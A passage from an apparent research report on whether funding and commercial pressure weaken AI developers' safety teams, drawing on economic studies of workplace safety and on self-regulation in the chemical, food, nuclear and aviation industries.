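### Other reasons why teams shrink

General layoffs explain Twitter's cuts and the closure of what remained of Microsoft's ethics and society team fairly well, and they explain part of the shrinkage at Meta. They do not explain OpenAI's closures, which were not layoffs. If general layoffs were the only cause, safety teams would lose about the same share of their staff as other teams. Twitter's engineers did lose about the same share as its safety team, but most companies do not publish the numbers needed to make this comparison.

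Conflict with senior managers fits Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in 2020 better than any financial explanation. It also fits some of the departures from OpenAI after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman. But such conflicts can have commercial causes. Gebru's paper was about large language models, which Google was using, and Jan Leike complained that OpenAI put products ahead of safety.

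Companies most often explain these cuts as reorganisation, which is usually accurate but leaves open why managers wanted the change. A reorganisation counts against the commercial explanation only if something else prompted it. At Microsoft in 2022, the reason given on a recording was commercial pressure. Meta moved most of its Responsible AI team into the group building its new AI products, which suggests similar priorities, but no comparable recording has come out.

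Competition for staff may be the most neglected of these causes. In 2025 Meta tried to hire rivals' researchers with offers that included one package "well north of $200 million", and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic raised their pay in response, according to the Center for AI Safety's *EU Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Safety researchers have many of the same skills, and several have moved between OpenAI and Anthropic. Investment in one developer can therefore shrink the safety team at another, even if the second has raised no money. Such a move matters less for safety than a layoff, because the researcher is still doing safety work at another developer.

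Some departures are ordinary turnover. With annual staff turnover of 10%, a safety staff of 200 would lose 20 people a year, and a few of them would probably write public letters. Several researchers and executives left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within days of each other in February 2026. Tech Brew (2026) said that turnover is normal at large technology companies, but that so many prominent exits pointed to a deeper conflict between safety and revenue. Two of the people it discussed, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, said friendly farewells when they left xAI, and Musk suggested that he had pushed them out. Their exits add to the impression of a wave but are little evidence of what is happening to safety teams.

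Commercial pressure in general fits these cases better than outside investment does. Google, Meta and Microsoft all had products to protect or launch when they weakened their safety teams, and none of them was relying on a new investor. Outside money may still make the pressure worse at companies that cannot fund themselves, but these cases differ too much to measure the effect.

### What would a proper test need?

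A researcher would need the same information from every large developer, every three months, starting at least two years before the funding events of interest:

- The number of safety staff by type of work, using one definition for all companies, with hires, resignations, layoffs and transfers listed separately.
- The computing power that safety teams receive, the weeks they have for testing before each release, and who can block a launch.
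- The number of other researchers and of employees in total.
- The date on which investors and the company agreed each deal, the amount, any rights that came with it, and how many months the company could have lasted without the money.
- Changes of chief executive, general layoffs and the release dates of major models.

A study should compare developers that raised money with developers that did not over the same months. It should also compare safety teams with other research teams in the same company, so that company-wide growth or layoffs do not distort the result.

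An invented example shows why both comparisons matter. Developer A raises money, and over the next year its safety staff grow from 50 to 60 while its other researchers grow from 500 to 900. Developer B raises nothing, and its safety staff grow from 40 to 44 while its other researchers grow from 400 to 440. Developer A has made no cut, so it would not appear on a list of closed teams, and it has hired more safety staff than B. But it now has 6.7 safety staff for every 100 other researchers, down from ten, while B still has ten. If this happened repeatedly, it would suggest that investment leads developers to expand other research faster than safety.

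Cause and effect are hard to separate because investors prefer companies that are already growing fast, and these companies might have let safety fall behind anyway. The most useful cases would be changes in funding unrelated to the developer's own plans, such as a round delayed by a fall in the stock market. If safety teams fell behind after rounds that went ahead but not after rounds that the market delayed, investment would be a more likely cause. If they began to fall behind a year before the planned round, whether or not it was delayed, something else was probably responsible.

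Staff who move between developers create another problem. Suppose developer A uses its new money to hire five safety researchers from developer B. Investment then appears to be good for safety because A's team has grown, but B's has shrunk by the same number and the total is unchanged. Anyone studying the question would have to track where individual researchers go as well as the size of each team.

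There are also very few large developers. Suppose three of the seven companies in the first table raise money in the same quarter, and those three then have the three largest falls in safety staff. Chance alone would produce that result one time in 35, so it would be suggestive evidence at best that investment predicts cuts. A convincing answer would need data from many quarters, and probably from smaller AI companies too.

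Some of the data already exist. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* has databases of developers' funding, revenue, computing power and total staff, as well as a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. A researcher could use the archive to check whether the share of postings for safety jobs falls after a funding round. The result would be only a rough guide. Epoch AI warns that postings show which jobs a company wants to fill rather than who works there, and that one posting can lead to ten hires or none. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* describes a newer count of staff and spending at every AI safety organisation that its author could find, made almost entirely from public information. It covers a single period, so researchers could use it as a starting point but would need later counts to measure a trend.

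The companies hold most of the missing data. X Corp. gave exact numbers of safety engineers to a regulator that could demand them, but most AI developers left the same kind of question blank in a voluntary survey. A regulator with similar powers could ask each developer for quarterly figures and publish them after a delay. The delay would protect hiring plans, and researchers could still test whether outside investment predicts safety-team cuts.

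## Does financial pressure reduce safety in industries where it can be measured?

Many American employers must log their workers' injuries, mines report theirs every quarter, and Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, records which patients die. Economists have used these records to test whether firms become more dangerous when they are short of money or in a hurry to earn it, which nobody can yet test at AI developers. Firms usually do become more dangerous, often by something like 5 to 15%, but some new owners and outside observers have made firms safer. In metal mining, which offers the best evidence, extra cash reduced injuries, while the chance to earn more by producing more increased them.

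### Firms that run short of money

A company that can't easily raise cash may put off repairs and training even when they would pay for themselves. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, tested this by linking government survey data on injuries at individual workplaces from 2002 to 2009 to the accounts of the companies that owned them. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation (a typical-sized difference), injuries at its workplaces rose the following year by 5.6% of the average rate. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%. They compared each workplace with itself in other years, so the result doesn't simply reflect heavy industry borrowing more.

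Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this pattern disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. So they studied three events that changed some companies' cash much more than others': a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. Their estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow lowers injuries by about 8 to 12%.

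None of these events gave companies cash at random, and the companies that gained may have differed from the others in ways the data didn't capture. But a hidden difference is a less likely explanation, because it would have to produce the same pattern in three unrelated episodes. An earlier, smaller study by Filer and Golbe found that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that it did not compare each firm with itself over time, and that a firm can cut safety spending in ways that inspectors don't penalise.

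Companies that aren't poor can also underfund safety. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

Lenders can add to the pressure. A loan contract often includes a covenant, a promise to keep some financial figure, such as net worth, above a set level. If the figure drops even slightly below that level, the lender can demand early repayment or tougher terms. *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) used this cut-off to study 2,049 American companies between 2000 and 2017. In the year after a company broke a covenant, recorded accidents rose by 22% and safety penalties by 83%. The rise in accidents appeared only at companies with heavy debts or no credit rating, and it was weaker where more workers belonged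 to unions.

These accident figures come from a database of enforcement actions, so they leave out injuries that never led to one. Companies that break a covenant are also usually in financial trouble already, which could itself affect safety. Comparing companies just above and just below the cut-off helps with this problem, because they should be in similar trouble, but only those below it have given their lender new power.

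### Forecasts, and the analysts who make them

Companies with plenty of cash can still be under pressure from the stock market. In one quarter of 2004, eBay missed analysts' forecast of its earnings per share by one cent and its share price fell 22% (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, 2017). Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether managers avoid such falls partly by compromising their workers' safety.

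*Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, an article in UCLA Anderson Review, describes a study of 868 American companies from 2002 to 2011 that used more than 35,000 yearly injury records from individual workplaces. It reports that injury rates were 5 to 15% higher at companies that met earnings forecasts, or beat them by no more than two cents a share, than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The median was 4.24 injuries a year per 100 employees in the first group and 3.69 in the second.

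Managers seem to have reached their targets partly by making people work harder. In the companies that just met forecasts, 10% more output per employee was associated with about 1% more injuries, relative to the other companies. Injuries were also higher where these companies had made unusual cuts to discretionary spending. Company accounts don't list safety spending separately, so this category includes training and supervision but also much else.

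Caskey and Ozel could observe only whether a company ended up close to its forecast, not how much pressure it was under. A company that tried hard and missed by a cent presumably felt the same pressure, but it is in the comparison group. The findings therefore apply more to companies that narrowly hit a target than to all companies that were chasing one. Companies that narrowly meet forecasts may also differ in other ways that affect safety.

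Analysts can also improve safety by questioning managers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (Bradley, Mao and Zhang, 2018) covered 1,856 companies over the same years. An increase in analyst coverage from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a 16.4% lower injury rate. Companies with more analysts were more likely to include safety in the chief executive's pay contract, and their managers were more likely to discuss it on calls with investors. In the published version, the relationship was stronger at companies with weak internal governance, presumably because outside attention had more to correct there.

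Analysts might prefer well-run companies, which would also be safer. To address this, Bradley and colleagues looked at companies that lost analysts because a brokerage closed or merged, which had nothing to do with safety at those companies. Injury rates at their workplaces became 33.2% higher than at similar workplaces. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is surprising because a company usually loses only one analyst when a brokerage closes, and the increase is twice the difference in injury rates between companies with few analysts and companies with many.

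The two findings about analysts can both be true, since Bradley and colleagues still found fewer injuries after accounting for companies' attempts to meet forecasts. Managers can neglect safety to meet a narrow quarterly target even if steady attention from the same analysts makes them more careful.

### Metal mines: scarce money against costly delay

These studies suggest that firms are less safe when money is short, but other research finds that injuries across the economy rise in booms, when money is plentiful. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, explain this apparent conflict by separating the effect of having more money from the effect of having more to gain from producing quickly, which usually occur together.

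In their model, a firm chooses its output and its safety equipment to make this sum as large as possible:

p·q − κ·A(q, T(q), E) − R·E

Here q is output and p is its price. A is the number of accidents, and κ is what each one costs the firm, for instance in insurance premiums, higher wages and bad publicity. T is safety training, which falls as output rises because workers can't dig and train at the same time. E is safety equipment, and R is what the firm pays for it, including the cost of finance, so R falls when the firm's finances improve.

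A higher price makes every tonne more valuable. The firm works faster and trains less, and both cause accidents. It can also afford better equipment, which prevents them. The total effect on accidents is

(Aq + AT·T′)·dq/dp + AE·dE/dp,

where Aq, AT and AE are the changes in accidents from a little more output, training or equipment, and T′ is the change in training as output rises. The first part is positive and the second negative, so theory alone can't say which is larger. If the firm receives extra cash but its price stays the same, it has no reason to produce more. Only the second part remains, and accidents should fall.

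Metal mines suit this test unusually well because no single mine can influence the world price of its metal or ore. When the Soviet Union broke up, for example, Russia sold large amounts of aluminium abroad and the world price fell, which had nothing to do with how American managers treated their workers. Charles and colleagues matched world prices for 16 metals and ores from 1983 to 2015 to quarterly reports from roughly 2,500 American mines.

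After a 1% rise in the price of a mine's metal, its workers put in 0.33% more hours in the next quarter, and its injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15%. A 20% price rise would therefore increase the injury rate by about 3%. For each 1% rise in the price, inspectors found 0.13% more safety violations during routine inspections, and 0.05% more violations that they blamed on serious negligence by the employer. The increase in negligence violations suggests that managers, and not only tired workers, became less careful.

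Charles and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- Workers might report more injuries in good times because they are less afraid of losing their jobs. But severe injuries, which are hard to hide, also increased.
- Mines hire in a boom, and new workers get hurt more often. Injuries among people with less than six months at the mine did rise about three times as much as among others, but they rose among experienced workers too.
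- Prices and injuries might follow some common trend. Future prices, however, had no relationship with present injuries.

To isolate the effect of cash, the study looked at companies that owned mines for different metals. When silver becomes more expensive, a company with a silver mine and a gold mine has more money to spend on both, but its gold is worth no more than before. A 1% rise in the average price of the metals from a company's other mines lowered a mine's injury rate by 0.021%. The effect was almost the same when the other mines were in different counties, which makes it unlikely that the company was just moving workers between mines. The price of a metal that the company did not produce had no effect.

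The results suggest that both effects exist, and that a price rise causes enough haste to outweigh the safety its extra cash can buy. Dividing 0.15 by 0.021 gives about seven, but this ratio doesn't measure how much more costly delay matters than scarce money. Nobody observed how much of the silver mine's extra income reached the gold mine, and the 0.15% is a net figure, from which the benefit of extra cash has already been subtracted.

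Another comparison supports this. A 1% price rise increased injuries by 0.074% at mines whose owner had no other mine, and by 0.164% at mines in larger groups, which needed the money less because they could already draw on cash from elsewhere. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, so it deserves less confidence than the main result.

About two-thirds of the mines produced gold, so the findings may apply less well to other metals. Charles and colleagues also studied short-term price movements. A company that expected high prices to last for ten years might train more people and buy better equipment, making it safer than these estimates imply.

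### When ownership changes

Private-equity firms buy whole companies, largely with borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. Studies of these purchases have found opposite results in different industries.

The worst results come from nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) followed 4.2 million Medicare patients who had short stays in American for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017. Private-equity firms bought 1,674 of about 12,400 homes in those years. At the homes they bought, the share of patients who died during their stay or within 90 days afterwards rose by about 2% in a simple before-and-after comparison with other homes.

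That comparison makes the new owners look better than they should, because the homes began to take healthier patients after the purchase. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this by using how far patients lived from each home. Patients tend to choose a nearby home, and living near a private-equity home has little to do with how ill someone is. Among patients who went to such a home because it was closer, deaths were 11% higher.

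The homes' own records suggest why. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient, although the homes increased registered nurse staffing. Interest payments more than tripled. Quality fell most at homes with larger debts and at those that relied more on Medicare. Buyers chose which homes to acquire, so the result might not apply to other homes.

By contrast, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that workplaces became safer for workers after private-equity firms bought listed American companies between 1997 and 2007. They matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry. Over the four years after a purchase, injuries per employee fell by 11.1 to 15.0% compared with the matched workplaces. The improvement began in the second year, about when new procedures would start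 to work. Inspectors also found fewer violations, so the companies were probably not just hiding injuries.

Several executives told Cohn and colleagues about closer monitoring and a longer planning horizon. One former private-equity executive said that owners sometimes planned for lower earnings in the first two years, and that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment". These accounts may be self-serving, but other evidence fits them. Injuries fell most at companies that many analysts had followed and whose shareholders had traded often. Companies that were already private when they were bought showed no improvement, though that sample was small. Buyers may also have picked companies that were about to improve anyway.

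*Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2022) found that safety in coal mines got worse when listed companies owned them, mainly where productivity rose most. The decline was especially large where the previous private owner had strong local ties, so the loss of a careful owner may explain some of the apparent effect of stock-market pressure.

In nuclear power, profit-seeking owners did better on safety than many people expected. From the late 1990s, regulated utilities sold about half of America's reactors to companies that competed on the open electricity market. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not, and found that safety improved after the sales. Fires, unplanned power changes and enforcement actions became less common, and workers received less radiation. The sold reactors also produced more electricity,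 which might have been expected to cause more accidents.

In a separate article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) explains that a reactor is cheap to run once it is built, so its owner loses a lot of money every day it is offline, and a safety problem can close it for months. Regulated utilities could pass many of their costs on to customers, so they had less reason to worry about shutdowns. Unsafe events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and the data can't show what happened to the risk of a catastrophe. Hausman also warns that the result depends on a strict regulator with the power to shut plants, and might not hold for a plant that is about to close.

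### Why the results differ

| Setting | What changed | What made harm costly to the firm | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies (Caskey and Ozel) | A forecast to meet | Injury insurance, and unions at some workplaces | 5 to 15% more injuries |
| Metal mines (Charles and colleagues) | A higher price for the mine's metal | Regular inspections and fines | 0.15% more injuries per 1% on the price |
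| Nursing homes (Gupta and colleagues) | Private-equity purchase | Public star ratings, which few patients act on | 11% more deaths |
| Listed companies (Cohn and colleagues) | Private-equity purchase | Fines, and a later sale of the company | 11 to 15% fewer injuries |
| Listed companies (Bradley and colleagues) | More analysts | Analysts' attention | 16% fewer injuries |
| Nuclear plants (Hausman) | Sale to competitive owners | A regulator that can shut the plant | Fewer unsafe events, by an uncertain amount |

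Whether financial pressure reduces safety depends largely on whether the owner can profit from carelessness. In nuclear power, an unsafe event stops production, so accidents cost more when output is more valuable. A mine can usually keep operating after a worker breaks an arm, so a higher price for its output increases the reward for speed while the cost of an injury stays roughly the same.

The owner's plans also matter. A private-equity firm that hopes to sell a manufacturer in five years wants the company's records to look good to buyers. Cohn and colleagues found that the companies whose injuries fell most were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way to sell. By contrast, nursing homes get about three-quarters of their revenue from the government, and patients have trouble judging the quality of care, so a home that provides worse care can keep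 its income.

Debt is the most consistent warning sign. Private-equity purchases usually increase it, and where debts were larger, care in nursing homes deteriorated more and injuries elsewhere fell less. This agrees with the earlier evidence on heavily indebted companies, and suggests that a private-equity owner's effect on safety depends partly on how much of the purchase price the company has to repay.

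Outside checks can weaken the effect of financial pressure by giving managers a short-term reason to prevent injuries. The forecast effect that Caskey and Ozel measured was smaller in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries raised insurance costs more, and at companies that relied on government contracts. Governments often restrict bids from companies with poor safety records, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

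### Which findings carry over to AI developers?

The mining study suggests that a developer's funding and the demand for its products may affect safety differently. Investment alone is roughly like a higher silver price for the gold mine, because it lets managers pay for things they could not afford before. A surge in demand for chatbots is more like a higher gold price, because it makes each week of delay more expensive. If developers behave like mines, investment alone should make them a little safer, and a surge in demand should make them less careful.

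Investors often arrive because of the boom and expect the company to grow, so a single funding round can bring both money and pressure to grow. But the haste that critics blame on the investment may have come from the market instead. The break-up of Microsoft's ethics and society team fits this reading, since Microsoft was in a hurry to launch products but was not short of money.

Extra cash improves safety only if a firm was short of money. A developer that can already hire all the testers it wants will gain little safety from another $10 billion, so the money would do less to offset the effect of growing demand on safety. Mines in larger groups follow this pattern, and it may be the most useful prediction for the richest developers. It also fits the cuts at Google and Meta better than a shortage of funds does.

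But a developer can have plenty of money and still not have enough chips, as Jan Leike's complaint about Superalignment suggested. When chips are short, more demand for the developer's products means it gives up more revenue by using chips for safety research instead of serving customers.

The evidence on quarterly forecasts applies most directly to Google, Microsoft and Meta, which are publicly traded and have analysts following them. It would also apply to OpenAI if the company sold shares to the public. A private developer has no published earnings forecast to meet, though its investors may set revenue targets that work in a similar way. Based on the measured effect alone, a stock-market listing would be a reason to expect somewhat less care, perhaps by a tenth, but not the collapse of a safety programme.

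Debt deserves more attention than it gets in arguments about AI investors. Research on debt covenants suggests that a developer's safety work would be at risk if it borrowed heavily to build data centres and its revenue then fell short of expectations. Twitter faced an extreme form of this pressure after Elon Musk bought it, but its case is not clear evidence that safety suffers more than other work.

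### Where the comparison fails

Mining injuries appear in official records within months, but there is no comparable public record of the harm from each AI developer's models, and some of the worst possible harms have never happened. Hausman had the same difficulty with reactor meltdowns and used fires and unplanned power changes as proxies. For AI, researchers would first have to establish which small failures predict a disaster.

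Workers also have some leverage over an unsafe employer. They can demand higher wages for dangerous work or join a union, and their injuries can raise the employer's insurance premiums. People outside an AI developer mostly lack these options. Their position is closer to that of nursing-home patients, who can't easily judge the quality of the provider they depend on, or of people who live near a factory. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study in which American companies released 15% more toxic material when they were close to their earnings forecast than when they were far from it. This suggests that pressure to meet a target can harm outsiders as well as staff.

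Most of the companies in these studies had to obey detailed safety laws enforced by inspectors, so the estimates show how much financial pressure matters when the law already limits what managers can cut. AI developers still write most of their own safety rules, even under California's law. The same pressure could do more damage where managers have more freedom, though no study has measured how much more.

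Journalists, researchers and former employees watch AI developers much more closely than most people watch a warehouse or a mine. This may favour AI developers, because the study of analysts suggests that attention can make managers more careful. But those analysts could study injury records and question managers about them. An outsider who doesn't know how long a developer tested its model has much less to ask about.

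These studies also measured injuries, deaths and violations rather than the number of safety staff. Staffing and safety can move in opposite directions. After private-equity purchases of listed companies, employment at the average workplace fell by 13% while injuries also fell, and job losses were larger at workplaces that were already fairly safe. In nursing homes, a 3% cut in nursing assistants' hours coincided with a much larger percentage increase in deaths, even though the homes added registered nurses. At an AI developer, the equivalent of those assistants' hours would be the time testers spend on each model.

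## What happened when other industries regulated themselves?

Industries that write and check their own safety rules have a mixed record. American nuclear operators became much safer after 1979, while chemical companies in a well-known safety programme cut pollution no faster than companies outside it. Self-regulation has worked best when inspectors were independent of the company they inspected and companies faced consequences for ignoring them. AI developers meet few of the conditions that helped the nuclear operators.

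### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 its main American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and made every member join. Jennifer Nash, who has compared such codes, found that trade associations impose them only where the public and government think an industry is unsafe or can't be trusted.

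As King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Responsible Care had ten principles and more than 100 management practices. These specified procedures for companies to have, but not results to achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association, whose approach one board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel members but had never done so.

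Without penalties, members could benefit from the industry's better reputation and leave the work to others. Suppose one company spends $10 million on a clean-up, and the resulting improvement in the industry's reputation is worth $100 million to all the members combined. If the association's roughly 180 members were all the same size, the company that paid would get back only about $560,000. A company would need more than a tenth of the industry to gain from paying alone, and King and Lenox suggest that a few giants like Du Pont did have enough at stake. In *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) also warns of adverse selection, in which companies with poor records may join to hide among better ones, and moral hazard, in which members may relax their efforts once they have joined.

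King and Lenox tested the programme using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members had higher emissions than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, but after 1990 the decline sped up only among non-members.

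The difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. Few companies joined or left during those years, so this stricter test had little data to draw on. The companies that joined may also have been the ones that found pollution hardest to cut.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this partly by looking at conditions at a company's other plants. For example, if local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, the company has more reason to join the programme, but that pressure shouldn't directly affect pollution at its plant in Louisiana. Using this method, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, enough to cancel nearly four years of the industry's usual progress. An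 earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found increases of 7 to 9% in some calculations of air pollution per employee, but no clear change on average. The evidence that the programme failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made pollution worse.

Membership does seem to have reduced accidents, though the size of the reduction is very uncertain. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that it prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents, a fall of roughly 15% from the same baseline.

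The two results can both be true, because an explosion harms the company as well as its neighbours. It wrecks equipment, injures workers and gets into the news, so even a selfish company wants to learn how others prevent one. Routine emissions mostly harm people outside the plant, and few of them notice. King and Lenox add that the programme's members had joined to protect their reputation, which a trade association can also do by changing what the public thinks. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article by King for the Tuck School of Business, reports that Responsible Care raised chemical companies' share prices by making people worry less about chemical production.

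King writes that the industry responded to the study by changing the programme's leadership, introducing outside checks and designing a way to discipline members. He thinks this helped, and cites evidence that members became more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste. But two later studies found no detectable effect from the outside checks, which became compulsory in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined accidents at 1,136 plants, but accidents are rare, so it could have missed a small benefit. A likely reason the studies found no effect is that companies hired their own certifiers, who mainly checked that a management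 system existed.

### Salt in British food

Salt raises blood pressure, and about 80% of the salt that British people ate in the early 2000s was in processed food. A baker who cut salt when competitors didn't risked losing customers to them. In 2003 the Food Standards Agency, a government body, began persuading manufacturers to make the cuts together. It wanted average intake to fall from 9.5 grams a day to 6 grams by 2010.

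*To Legislate or Not to Legislate?* (Charlton, Webster and Kowal, 2014) describes how this worked. The agency calculated how much salt each kind of food contributed, starting with white bread at about 10%, and negotiated a target for each. Less salty products in each category had already reached these targets, so companies could not easily argue that the cuts were impossible. Bread and cereal makers agreed to reduce salt by 10% a year for three years. Companies reported their own progress, but the agency also kept a database of salt levels in food and measured salt in urine samples from the public. Advertisements warned people about salt, and the share who knew the recommended limit rose from 3% to 34% within a year.

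No company faced a fine for missing a target. Average salt intake still fell by 15% to 8.1 grams by 2011, according to *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets* (Bandy, Amies-Cull and colleagues, 2026). That was well above the 6-gram goal, but it was a real achievement for a voluntary scheme.

A new government then moved the work to the Department of Health and made it part of the Public Health Responsibility Deal, which began in 2011. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”* (2015) explains that companies chose which pledges to sign, wrote their own plans and reported on them each year. The department still tracked salt intake through surveys, and targets for individual foods remained. But businesses held the largest share of seats on the governing bodies, and companies faced no penalty for refusing to join. A year after the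 scheme announced new salt targets for 2017, Unilever, Kellogg's and McDonald's had not signed up. Companies also weakened a separate pledge on calories by changing what they had to report from "progress" to "actions".

Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake*, compared trends before and after the deal began. Men's daily salt intake fell by 0.20 grams a year before the deal and 0.11 grams a year after it. Women's fell by 0.12 grams a year before and 0.07 grams after. The researchers estimated that if the earlier trends had continued, England would have had about 9,900 fewer cases of heart disease and stroke and 1,500 fewer cases of stomach cancer between 2011 and 2018.

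The main question is whether the earlier trends could have continued. Alun Hughes, a professor of physiology, told the Science Media Centre that this was plausible but impossible to verify. Manufacturers presumably made the easiest cuts first, so progress might have slowed under any scheme. Another expert, Tom Sanders, doubted the disease estimates and pointed out that many people find unsalted food unpalatable. The public campaign also faded, so it is hard to blame the slowdown entirely on weaker oversight.

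Later evidence supports the critics but doesn't settle the matter. Average salt intake had risen to 8.4 grams by 2017–18, and Bandy and colleagues report that companies met only half of the 2017 targets for groceries. Britain then set voluntary targets for 2024. A health minister said in an answer published by Parallel Parliament that the next survey of salt in adults' urine will start only in late 2026. Its results, which could show whether the targets worked, are due in 2029, five years after the deadline. The government now plans a wider standard for healthy food, aimed at retailers. BakeryandSnacks' *Why salt reduction is getting harder for food makers* (2026) predicts compulsory reporting from 2027, before any binding targets.

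### The nuclear operators' own inspectors

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began in March 1979 when a valve stuck open. Barkett and colleagues explain that operators there were used to handling small faults informally, and that they misunderstood the reactor's condition because their instrument readings were contradictory. A presidential commission blamed both the industry and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year.

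Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team of its staff and experienced people from other plants to each site for about two weeks to watch operators work and look for weaknesses. The team grades the plant. The public never sees the grades, but chief executives learn each other's at a private meeting. A bad grade is embarrassing there and can raise the premium the company pays to the industry's mutual insurer.

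The regulator can do much more than INPO, because it can close a plant. King and Lenox note that INPO had twice shown the regulator its assessment of a plant, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown order. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how much this power mattered. INPO had complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the plant's owner changed little. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then harshly criticised the owner's senior managers, and the company's top executives soon left.

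Rees's title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all. This gave the best-run companies a selfish reason to help the worst. They could also share what they knew without losing customers to each other, because most were regulated local monopolies.

The number of times a typical reactor's safety systems automatically shut it down fell from about seven a year in 1980 to fewer than two by 1990. Rees gives INPO much of the credit for making plants safer. He may be right, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Because all the companies joined INPO at once, researchers can't compare members with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention the same problem in other concentrated industries.

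The system did not catch everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the regulator had found it. A few months earlier, the regulator had considered ordering the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but it let the owner wait until February 2002.

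### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots couldn't overcome it.

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a more efficient version of the A320 that Airbus had announced. Updating the 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and if the regulator accepted the MAX as a version of the existing 737, airlines could also avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots. But the new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added MCAS to compensate. Barkett and colleagues recount that MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing later gave it more power and let it rely on a single sensor, and at each step someone judged the change acceptable.

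A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots turned out to need simulator training. It also found that managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule. These are unusually concrete examples of commercial pressure. The promised discount gave Boeing a financial reason not to admit that MCAS was important enough to require pilot training.

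America's aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), should have been able to resist this pressure, since no airliner can carry passengers without its approval. But it had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. These employees were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by the House committee, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the FAA did not fully understand MCAS, partly because Boeing had not fully explained to it how the system had changed. The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers in favour of Boeing.

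Barkett and colleagues consider the 737 MAX the clearest illustration of why self-regulation is not enough. It is a slightly awkward example because the aircraft was never purely self-regulated, and a public authority had full legal power to stop it. The more specific lesson is that a regulator can lose the practical ability to use its power if it depends on the company to find and explain the problems.

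The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, so the company had a strong financial reason to avoid them. But the managers who approved the design evidently did not expect the plane to crash. A large penalty can't make managers careful about a danger they don't believe in. An independent reviewer might have changed their minds.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

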